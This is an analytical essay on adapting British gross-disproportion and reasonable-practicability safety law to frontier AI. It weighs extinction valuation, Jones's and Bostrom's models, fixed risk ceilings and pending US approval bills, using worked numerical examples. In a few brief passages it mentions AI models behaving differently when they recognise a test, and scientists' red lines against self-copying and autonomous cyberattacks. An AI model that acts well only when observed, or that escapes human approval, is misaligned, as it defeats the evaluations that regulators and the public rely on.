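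Di Francesco and colleagues think their framework applies broadly to computer models that inform high-consequence decisions. Its way of valuing information does carry over to frontier AI. Suppose the £1 billion safeguard is equally likely to remove a risk of 1 in 100 or one of 1 in a million. On average it is worth about £10 billion, so with a disproportion factor of 1 the developer should buy it. Research that revealed the true figure would have a 50% chance of saving the developer £1 billion, so it would be worth up to about £500 million.

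The rest of the method applies only to parts of a frontier system. A developer could use it on a filter that sorts requests into harmless and dangerous, because the developer can test the filter on thousands of examples and put a price on false alarms. The developer would still need to know the cost of letting a dangerous request through, which depends on estimates like Righetti's.

The method does not work for a whole frontier model. The weld system has four possible answers and a cost for each mistake, while a general-purpose model can produce any text and often act on it, so nobody can list all the outcomes. Testing is also a problem. Using the same statistics, it would take about 20,000 tests without a failure to reach an estimated failure rate of 1 in 20,000 uses, and a widely used model might handle that many requests in seconds. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which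 is harder to achieve than with welds because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and attackers look for the cases that testers missed.

### What is extinction worth?

Valued at £2 million each, 8 billion lives are worth £16 quadrillion, more than 100 times what the world produces in a year. That sum is finite, so the calculation is still possible. With a factor of 10, a developer would have to adopt a £1 billion safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by only 1 in 160 million, but no method of estimating AI risk is nearly that precise.

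The price per death still has some meaning for small changes in extinction risk, because it reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks. If a safeguard makes extinction less likely by 1 in a million, each person's risk of death falls by the same amount, which is worth £2 at the British valuation. The price stops making sense for larger changes, because a ten-percentage-point reduction would be worth £200,000 to each person, more than most people in the world could pay. The price also leaves out everyone who would have lived later if extinction had not happened.

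*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) avoids setting a price per death by estimating how much consumption society should give up. In its model, an idealised planner facing a risk of about 1%, the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates, would spend at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it, or trillions of dollars a year worldwide. The result depends on the assumption that safe AI would bring great abundance, and it also assumes that the spending removes the risk entirely. The figure is a budget for all safety work together, so it does not help a regulator decide whether a particular safeguard deserves a share.

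*Clear, Compelling Arguments* briefly claims, without giving a calculation, that reasonable practicability eases the problem of seemingly infinite severity. This is only partly right. If extinction is infinitely bad, a developer can still rank safeguards by how much each reduces the probability of extinction per pound spent, because the severity is the same for each one and cancels out. But the developer never reaches a point where it may stop adding safeguards.

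Under the paper's approach, the "risk owner", here the developer, may deploy a system once it considers further risk reductions grossly disproportionate. A developer that does so has treated extinction as a finite loss. The principle lets it avoid putting a figure on that loss, but an outsider could work out an upper bound from any safeguard it refused. If a developer using a disproportion factor of 10 refused a £1 billion measure that it believed would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in a million, it valued humanity's survival at less than £100 trillion.

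### HSE's rule for deep uncertainty

Under its precautionary rule, HSE expects the dutyholder to adopt a measure that looks reasonable on its face when serious harm to many people is plausible and the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule the measure out.

Frontier AI meets both conditions. Expert estimates for biological attacks describe a plausible route to mass death, and for many safeguards the ratio of cost to benefit could fall above or below any disproportion factor. A developer could not refuse such a safeguard by producing a low estimate, because someone else could produce an equally well-founded high one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a numerical score can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Under HSE's rule, such a score would not release the developer from its duty.

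Under the rule, the risk counts as low enough if neither the inspectors nor the operator can identify a further measure that looks reasonable on its face. HSE wants them to work together on this, with face-to-face discussions whenever many lives could be at stake.

This would work well for cheap AI safeguards. Filters on dangerous requests, checks on users who want exemptions and monitoring for misuse all look reasonable on their face, so a developer would have to adopt them even before anyone agreed on the probability of an attack. The £1 billion safeguard is harder to judge, since "reasonable" still implies some comparison with the benefit. An inspector could use the earlier threshold as a rough screen and ask whether the safeguard might plausibly remove a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. Experts may find that easier than estimating the exact reduction.

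Delay is a more serious difficulty. The operator of a chemical works can reach the end of a list of valves, walls and alarms, but an AI developer can always test for another month or release the model to fewer people. If delay counts as a measure, the developer may never reach the stopping point, but excluding it leaves out what may be the most effective precaution.

The stopping point also depends on how many safeguards people can think of. Developers and inspectors who barely understand how to control a model will run out of suggestions quickly, so the duty could end soonest where people know least. Each new safeguard would reopen the question, however, because HSE expects dutyholders to keep their safeguards under review and to adopt new technology unless they can demonstrate gross disproportion "unequivocally". Hardly any AI developer could do that on present evidence.

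Like the gross disproportion test, the rule sets no upper limit on risk. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe could satisfy it if nobody could think of another safeguard to add.

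## Whose costs and benefits count when the value of AI is disputed?

Under the British test, a company weighs its own sacrifice against the harm a safety measure would prevent. The product's benefits to everyone else mostly stay out of the calculation, because regulators leave that judgement to government. This works once a government has decided the country wants the activity. No government has made that decision about frontier AI in any detail, and people disagree about whether its faster arrival would save millions of lives or endanger everyone.

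### What goes on each side of the scale

HSE weighs the dutyholder's own net sacrifice against the deaths and injuries avoided and any savings to the public, such as lower costs for the emergency services. The people protected include workers, neighbours and anyone else whom the dutyholder's work foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they are its customers.

The comparison includes harm to everybody but only the company's own costs. For example, if a factory that makes a scarce medicine has to shut for a month to fit a safety valve, it can count its lost profit but generally can't count the suffering of patients who go without the medicine.

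Fingleton points out that nuclear regulators have occasionally interpreted the "trouble" part of the sacrifice broadly enough to include wider benefits, but that they can't count the carbon emissions a delayed reactor would have prevented. He wants ministers to consider these emissions when they define tolerable risk and disproportion. He quotes HSE's own 2001 guidance that it would be "quite proper for Government (as opposed to HSE)" to weigh such matters.

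This division of labour makes sense because inspectors know about valves and failure rates, not energy policy. A company that could count its value to society would also have an excuse to be less safe the more useful it was. But the division means that no one weighs some harms. Fingleton gives the example of a dockyard whose late safety improvements could make operations at sea less safe, which falls outside the dockyard's legal duty because that duty covers only the hazards it controls.

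### Letting the nuclear regulator count growth

In March 2026 the UK government promised to legislate so that ONR can take account of nuclear power's wider benefits. It described the change in one passage as an "ability to consider" national security, climate and economic growth, and in another as a statutory objective to further the government's goals in those areas. In a letter to the industry the same month, the government promised "an explicit secondary mandate" and listed energy in place of climate.

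A regulator that may consider growth can decide to give it no weight, while a regulator with an objective to promote growth would have to explain why it hadn't promoted it. "Secondary" presumably means that safety comes first, but it is still unclear what an inspector should do about a borderline safety measure that would delay a power station by a year.

The government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in May 2026, but by late July ministers had released very little about its contents, according to *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a note from the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers. The idea may spread beyond nuclear power. The law firm Osborne Clarke says a separate Regulating for Growth Bill would give growth more weight in the decisions of other regulators, including HSE, and would let ministers give them "strategic steers".

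Even in nuclear power, people dispute the benefits as well as the risks. Stirling and Johnstone think Britain has better alternatives. In Policy Brief, they also suspect that the government's motive is partly military, because maintaining the industry that builds Britain's submarines costs more than £5 billion a year. An inspector told to weigh growth would have to decide who was right or accept the government's view.

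### If delay is a sacrifice, whose is it?

Suppose testers find a weakness in a new AI model and need a month to fix it. If the developer releases the model at once, people will exploit the weakness and cause 200 expected deaths before the fix is ready. Waiting costs the developer £100 million in profit. It also delays a drug that researchers would discover with the model's help, and 1,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. A regulator could treat those 1,000 deaths in three ways. With a VPF of £2 million and a required factor of 10, the results are:

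| Treatment of the 1,000 deaths | Cost ÷ benefit | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | £100m ÷ £400m | 0.25 | Wait |
| Add them to the sacrifice | £2.1bn ÷ £400m | 5.25 | Wait |
| Subtract them from the lives saved | No net benefit | None | Release |

Leaving out the benefits that patients would lose is closest to current British law, under which only the lost profit counts, as it does when a plant shuts for safety work.

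If a regulator stretched "trouble" to cover wider benefits, it would count the lives lost by waiting as part of the sacrifice. The developer would then, perversely, have to wait even though waiting kills five times as many people as it saves, because the factor of 10 gives each life lost by waiting a tenth of the weight of each life saved. It makes sense to use the factor to favour lives over money, but not to favour some lives over others.

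Subtracting the deaths an AI model might prevent from the deaths it might cause treats all the lives equally. HSE already makes this subtraction when a measure moves risk from one group to another, as when a site switches from a tank to drums. However, it counts the added risk only as far as the dutyholder controls it, and an AI developer does not control the diseases its model might help cure. A regulator would therefore need a new rule. It would also need evidence of the benefits, since developers have an incentive to promise cures and nobody can audit a future discovery as they can a profit. If the rule counted wider benefits of releasing a model, such as faster growth, then to be fair it would also have to count wider harms, such as lost jobs. HSE considers neither at present, because it is concerned only with risks to people's health and safety.

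### Jones on spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should pay to make AI safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

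In the baseline version of the model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model gives no weight to future generations. Society keeps spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. Even so, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

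The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. An initial risk of 0.1% is enough to make the best level zero if nothing else changes. The case for large spending therefore depends heavily on how effective safety work is, which Jones assumes because nobody has measured it.

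For a regulator, the more important assumption is that safety spending reduces consumption but never slows AI down. In the model, the benefits of AI therefore arrive on the same date whatever society spends. The result supports funding more safety research, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether to delay an AI model.

### Bostrom on timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

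The simplest version of the argument has only two numbers. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence gave everyone the annual death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

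This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same comparison would give a break-even risk of 33%. Discounting future years also lowers the break-even risk, to about 44% with the full 1,400 years and a discount rate of 3% a year.

Bostrom then adds the option of delaying launch while safety research reduces the risk. In his model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it is longer when the initial risk is high and progress on safety is slow. If the risk is extreme and safety research does not reduce it, the best choice is never to launch. In many settings, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

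The timing model gives each person the same chance of dying in every year before the launch. That chance is 2.5%, which leaves 40 years of life on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, so the model's death rate is about three times too high for the next few years of waiting. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is about three years with the model's death rate and about eight with the actual one. This correction weakens the case for hurrying much more than the case against waiting for generations.

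Bostrom counts only people alive today, but in 2003 he found that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile as long as it makes extinction less likely. In a 2024 paper on whether to develop AI at all, Jones found that relatively large extinction risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Extra consumption matters less and less as people get richer, so it can't justify much risk of death, but extra years of life can. Bostrom and Jones have each reached both cautious and risk-tolerant conclusions, depending on which benefits and which people they counted.

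Commenting on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader predicted that people would quote its calculation to argue for speed, although it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people may be one part of a better view, but is not the view he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

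A society could follow both papers up to a point by spending heavily on safety while developing AI quickly. The papers conflict when a safeguard takes time. In the example of the flawed model, Jones's approach leaves out the 1,000 patients, while Bostrom's subtracts them.

### "A rival will build it anyway"

British guidance gives little support to a developer who argues that waiting saves nobody because a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model. HSE asks about the risk from the dutyholder's own work, and a competitor's model is outside the dutyholder's control. Similarly, a haulage firm can't justify delaying brake repairs by arguing that a less safe firm would take the job.

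Someone who cares about the outcome may find that answer too legalistic, since the developer could be right about what would happen. A better reply is to apply the argument to benefits as well as risks. If a rival is about to supply the same dangers, it will also supply the same cures, so the developer can't claim that its own delay will cause deaths. If an equivalent model comes out on the same day, the 200 deaths and the 1,000 deaths both drop out of the example, leaving only the developer's profit.

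The rival also has to release its model very soon after the developer would. If it releases a day later, the developer's wait still prevents about seven of the 200 deaths. The ratio of cost to benefit is then 7.5, which is below a required factor of 10, so the developer must wait.

A more sophisticated developer will argue, as Anthropic does, that pausing would leave its least careful competitors to set the pace of AI development. This could be true, but every competitor can make the same argument, and in Britain the dutyholder has to prove its defence. The argument also supports regulating all developers more than it supports excusing one. Jones thinks AI companies impose huge costs and benefits on outsiders, that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and that a tax on AI chips to fund safety research is worth studying.

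### People who never agreed

The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy accepts the risk for himself and gets the benefit if the operation succeeds, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model takes the risk on behalf of billions of people, some of whom may never be able to afford what the model produces.

Average life expectancy hides how unevenly the benefits are shared. Suppose only half the world would receive the life-extending treatment. The other half would gain nothing, so any risk would leave them worse off. Yet average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 720 years, and the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 94%.

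Defenders of speed can answer that delay doesn't have everyone's consent either, since the people who would die waiting for a cure never agreed to wait. That is a fair objection to treating delay as neutral. But a developer that releases a model exposes people to a new danger, whereas waiting leaves people with a disease they already had. British safety law is mostly about harm from new dangers.

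The British test already gives some protection to people who gain nothing from the activity that endangers them. It leaves out wider benefits, so a company can't use one person's gain to justify another person's danger. Fingleton's proposal to consider whether a measure would prevent a "desirable activity" would weaken this protection, since the people at risk may not be the ones who desire the activity.

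The protection has a gap that matters for AI, because most of the people at risk live abroad. A British regulator that counted only deaths in Britain would leave out more than 99% of the world's population. A developer would then have to adopt the £1 billion safeguard only if it removed about a 1 in 170 chance of a million deaths worldwide, rather than a 1 in 20,000 chance. The best remedy is for the regulator to count deaths equally wherever they happen, which would need a clear instruction from Parliament.

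### Is not building the model a safety measure?

The surest way to prevent harm from a model is not to build it. If the regulator treats not building it as one more measure, the test allows more risk the more the model is worth, which is also the drawback of treating closure as a measure for the dangerous factory. But if the regulator refuses to consider that option, the test can never rule a model out.

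The most practical reply is to separate the decision to build from decisions about how and when to release. In radiation protection, the justification principle covers the first kind of decision. The British test suits the second kind, because a developer can estimate the cost of a month's delay, a smaller release or a weaker version of the model. Bostrom's brief pause before full deployment is one such measure.

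In the example, a month's delay costs £100 million and the developer has to spend up to £20 million per death prevented, so it must keep waiting as long as another month would prevent at least five expected deaths. Each month prevents fewer deaths as the testers run out of serious weaknesses to fix, and the duty to wait ends once another month would prevent fewer than five.

When the danger is a catastrophe, though, the stopping point depends almost entirely on whether the benefits count. For an event that would kill a million people, five expected deaths is a 1 in 200,000 chance. A regulator that took such small chances seriously could keep a model off the market for years. If it also counted the 1,000 patients who die during each month of delay, another month would be justified only if it removed a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Counting the patients raises the threshold 200-fold, while removing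 the word "gross" would change it at most tenfold.

### Who decides what AI is worth?

The British test can't settle this dispute, because people disagree about how many patients would die waiting for delayed cures. A regulator still needs a figure, since leaving it out has the same effect as setting it at zero. Omitting it is tolerable in older industries, where a safety measure such as a new valve rarely delays a cure.

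The dispute matters much less for safeguards that cost money but cause little delay, such as monitoring for misuse or more research on how to control models. Jones's calculation supports paying for them if they work. Bostrom has no reason to object, since in his model rapid progress on safety allows an earlier launch. A regulator could apply the gross disproportion test to these safeguards now, whatever it thought about the value of AI.

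Before a long delay or refusal is considered, someone has to decide how much having AI sooner is worth, and whose gains and losses to include. Developers are badly placed to decide this because they profit if the value is set high. Inspectors have neither special knowledge of the question nor a mandate to settle it. The remaining option is elected governments, which already set the official value of preventing a death. They may well get this value wrong too, but voters can remove them if they do.

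## Could AI regulation combine a fixed limit with reasonable practicability?

A regulator could set a maximum level of risk for frontier AI and also require developers to reduce the risk below that maximum as far as is reasonably practicable. Experts in a 2024 survey mostly liked this design. The maximum is the hard part because nobody can yet estimate AI risk well enough to show that a developer has stayed below it. The best-known proposals for a fixed limit leave the number unspecified, and the main bills under discussion in the US Congress rely on an official's decision instead.

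### Proposals for a fixed limit

Much of the debate goes back to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which proposed that companies and regulators state how likely and how severe a harm they would accept. One such limit might be that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The paper did not propose values for X or Y.

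Their most persuasive reason for a limit is that it must be set in advance, because a company that has already paid to train a model has every incentive to conclude that the model's risk is acceptable. Limits on different dangers can also use the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a worse one. Limits also leave developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

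Other industries offer little help in choosing the fixed limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British authorities regarded an annual chance of 1 in a million as acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in 100 billion. Shipping regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should accompany each expected death, and measured that benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since much of the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in a developer's revenue.

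In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), a group convened at Oxford, suggest sorting models into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". To illustrate how tiers work, they give an example in which a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

They think numerical tiers would suit cyberattacks best, because minor attacks will probably come before major ones and existing reporting systems will record many of them. The possible outcomes of losing human control over AI vary too widely for a useful estimate of severity. Where numerical tiers wouldn't work, they would describe a few representative disaster scenarios in detail. A model that could bring about a whole scenario would go in the top tier, and one that showed signs of being able to bring about part of a scenario would go in a lower tier.

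As of September 2026, AI thresholds were still "largely qualitative and/or capability-based", according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons.

Some absolute limits don't use a probability. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. A bill Senator Bernie Sanders presented in September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Rules like these avoid arguments about percentages, but someone still has to decide which losses are serious and which systems are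 superintelligent.

### Can anyone check compliance?

Koessler and colleagues accept that the main objection to their proposal is that risk estimates are poor. Past incidents provide little data, and experts don't understand well why AI systems fail. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate.

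They reply that until estimates improve, a limit should inform decisions but not determine them. A company whose risk estimate exceeds the limit might have to commission more tests from outsiders, or tell its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto. But they would mainly use the limit to set capability thresholds. Analysts would start from the limit, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless certain safeguards were in place. Inspectors could then check abilities and safeguards, which are easier to test than the probability of a catastrophe.

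This reply makes the limit much less absolute. If a company may exceed the limit after telling its board, the limit only requires more scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues would even let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lenient, if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates, and a developer in a hurry will often believe that both conditions hold.

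Setting capability thresholds this way is more promising, if a regulator sets them rather than the company. A rule requiring certain safeguards for models with a certain ability can be strict even if the estimate behind it was rough. Speed limits work like this, since the police measure a car's speed and not the chance that its driver will kill someone.

Experts have no settled view on how strict a limit should be. Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 people to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The average rating was 0 for a strict rule, such as a ban on deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold. Respondents agreed much more (1.49) that a company whose system exceeds a threshold should first examine it further.

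### How the combined design would work

The survey also covered the three parts of the British framework:

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Risks above a certain level should be unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risks below a certain level should need no further safeguards | 0.91 |
| Between the two levels, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit | 0.90 |

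This is moderate support from about 120 people, and it is not entirely consistent. Respondents were neutral (0.02) on a statement that proposed only two tiers, one for unacceptable risks and one for broadly acceptable risks. Schuett and colleagues also warn that they never asked whether thresholds were appropriate, and that this omission may have implied that thresholds were appropriate.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the ceiling is a 1 in 1,000 annual chance that a developer's models cause a catastrophe killing a million people, and that regulators stop pressing for improvements once that chance falls to 1 in a million. In this example, the VPF is £2 million and the required disproportion factor is 10.

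A developer might adopt every known safeguard and still have a risk of 1 in 500. It would pass the gross disproportion test, since no known safeguard would remain whose cost could be weighed against the risk it would reduce. A fixed limit below 1 in 500 would still forbid the developer to release its models, however much profit it lost.

A second developer falls between the two levels, with a risk of 1 in 2,000, so a ceiling alone would require nothing more of it. But a safeguard costing £1 billion a year would halve the risk, preventing 250 expected deaths a year, worth £500 million. The cost is only twice the benefit, so the developer must adopt the safeguard. Another safeguard would cost £10 billion a year and reduce the risk by a further 1 in 20,000, worth £100 million. That cost is 100 times the benefit, so the developer may refuse.

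A third developer has a risk of 1 in 2 million, which is below the lower level. Even eliminating that risk would justify spending only £10 million a year, so inspectors' time is better used elsewhere. The developer must still adopt any cheap improvement it finds itself.

An activity may therefore continue only if its risk is below the ceiling, and the cost test then determines how much more the company must spend on safeguards. Koessler and colleagues point out that under this arrangement the cost of safeguards does not affect how much risk is acceptable, only what a company must do below the ceiling.

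### Who would set the ceiling and check the evidence?

In older industries such as nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, public agencies commonly set the limit on acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet it, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The American nuclear regulator, for example, expects operators to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Governments often acted only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures.

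Experts firmly oppose letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They prefer panels that include governments, companies, researchers and the people affected (1.08). A panel could recommend a figure and explain its reasoning, but an elected government should probably make the final choice, because it involves a judgement about what AI is worth. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to ensure that government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards.

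The developer would then have to show that its risk was below the ceiling. To make estimates harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the chance that someone acquires the pathogen and another the chance that they release it. Caputo and colleagues want companies to repeat the assessment from before training until after release, and government AI safety institutes to supply threat information that companies can't collect themselves.

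The law would also have to specify how sure the developer must be that the risk is below the ceiling, which can matter as much as the ceiling itself. Righetti estimated the chance of an epidemic started with AI help at about 1% a year, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. A 5% ceiling would allow this risk if the law used the central estimate, but forbid it if the law used the top of the range.

Someone independent has to challenge the developer's case. The experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). Accreditation is not enough if the developer chooses and pays the assessor, a weakness seen in the Nimrod case. A regulator could appoint the assessors and charge the developer for them. It would also need its own experts to tell good assessments from bad ones.

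### Adding up the risk

If each of ten developers has a separate 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 1 in 100. Caputo and colleagues observe that discussion tends to focus on each company's own process, although society accepts the risk from all of them together.

The American space industry provides a small precedent for a combined limit. Regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same and simplified licensing.

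An AI regulator could likewise set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers. With an industry limit of 1 in 1,000, each of ten developers would get 1 in 10,000, and every newcomer would reduce the others' shares. But if an attacker could get the same help from any of three models, adding up their risks would count one attack three times, and withdrawing one model would hardly reduce the danger. The regulator would have to estimate the industry's total risk directly and then work out which changes would lower it.

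A regulator would also have to choose a baseline. Righetti put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% even without AI help, so a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 on the total would be exceeded before AI added any risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to limit the increase AI causes when a danger already exists. They want regulators to express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They also warn against letting developers take into account the models they expect competitors to release, since each might then act recklessly because it expected the others to.

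Definitions affect the total too. California's and New York's laws count only deaths and damage from a single incident. A draft federal bill left out that condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Without the condition, a thousand small attacks aided by one model could together count as a catastrophe. The time limit matters just as much. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit companies, but note that it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

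### Approval instead of a number

Another way to set a ceiling is to let an official refuse to approve a model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. They do not report the most important detail, which is what a developer would have to prove to get approval. A regulator that had to refuse models with an "unreasonable" risk could weigh the benefits, but one that had to refuse any model that might cause a catastrophe could approve almost nothing.

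The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, contains several standards. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal use and release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also create an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", as one sponsor put it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

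A small chance of an enormous disaster, or a danger that builds up over years, might not qualify as "immediate". The emergency power would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

A third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues mention neither a numerical ceiling nor a cost test in any of the three bills. An earlier Senate draft came closer to the combined design because it paired a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, which normally involves weighing precautions against their cost (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

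The SAFE AI Act includes one kind of limit that inspectors could measure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to specify and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. An input such as computing power, like a radiation dose, is far easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, so a company could stay within the limit and still build something very harmful.

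The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give a company a reason to keep improving safety after it met the government's standards, much as the reasonable practicability duty does. Liability would work best for moderate harm. The worst disasters would cause more damage than a company and its insurers could pay for, so liability gives the company too little reason to prevent them.

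Requiring approval has advantages over setting a numerical limit. The authority can consider evidence that nobody knows how to convert into a probability, such as signs that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the evidence is poor, the model stays unreleased. But an official who approves one model and refuses another still draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. If the official doesn't publish the reasoning, developers can't plan for that line and the public can't object to it. The line may also move when a minister wants a national company to succeed.

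The authority also needs enough staff. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and developers may go ahead if it misses a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, models could be released before it finished evaluating them. Under a full approval system, a staff shortage would at first delay safe models along with dangerous ones. The agency would then face pressure to approve models it had barely examined.

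### The case against any ceiling

A fixed limit on risk can penalize a developer for looking for dangers. If a developer discovers a new way its model could cause mass deaths, it has to raise its risk estimate. If the new estimate exceeds the limit, it can no longer sell the model, while a competitor that never looked can keep selling its own. Under the gross disproportion test, the first developer would only have to pay for a proportionate remedy, so it would have less reason to avoid looking.

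A ceiling can also forbid a model that would do far more good than harm. A government can set a higher limit for a more beneficial technology, but it has to do so before anyone knows what the next model can do. And a ceiling in one country might leave AI development to careless developers elsewhere.

These are good reasons to set a ceiling with care, but I don't think they justify having none.

 

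Independent evaluators would look for dangers even if the developer didn't want to know about them, and a duty to report new dangers would make it harder for the developer to stay ignorant. The risk from foreign developers supports international agreement as much as it counts against national limits. Regulators also wouldn't need precise estimates to identify the worst breaches of a ceiling. If a model's estimated annual chance of causing a catastrophe were 10%, the model would exceed a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 even if the estimate were ten times too high.

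### The case against any cost test

Opponents of a cost test can object that it lets the second developer in the example knowingly leave in place a 1 in 20,000 annual chance of killing a million people because removing it would cost £10 billion. The developer keeps the money, and the people at risk never agreed to a price for their lives.

Comparing costs and benefits also tends to favour whichever side is easier to measure. The developer can document the cost of a safeguard from its accounts, while experts will dispute the benefit for years. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. Regulators can correct mistakes in ordinary safety law after an accident, but nobody would be left to do so after an extinction.

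The difficulty for these critics is that developers still need to know when they may stop reducing risk. Money, chips and skilled engineers are limited, and £10 billion spent on one small risk might remove a much larger one elsewhere. A rule that ignores cost can also lead people to weigh cost against risk without saying so, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared with medical devices. A fixed limit answers part of the moral objection, because it prevents a company from using cost to justify a risk that the government considers intolerable. How much of the objection it answers depends on how low the limit is.

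Critics could also keep the fixed limit and apply a different test below it. One is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many possible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them, so they don't have to agree on a single probability. The method is largely untested for frontier AI, and cost would probably still be one measure of acceptable performance. Another is a duty to use the best available technology, which Koessler and colleagues list among the alternatives to a numerical limit. Inspectors would not have to put a price on a catastrophe, but in a young industry the largest developers would heavily influence what counted as best.
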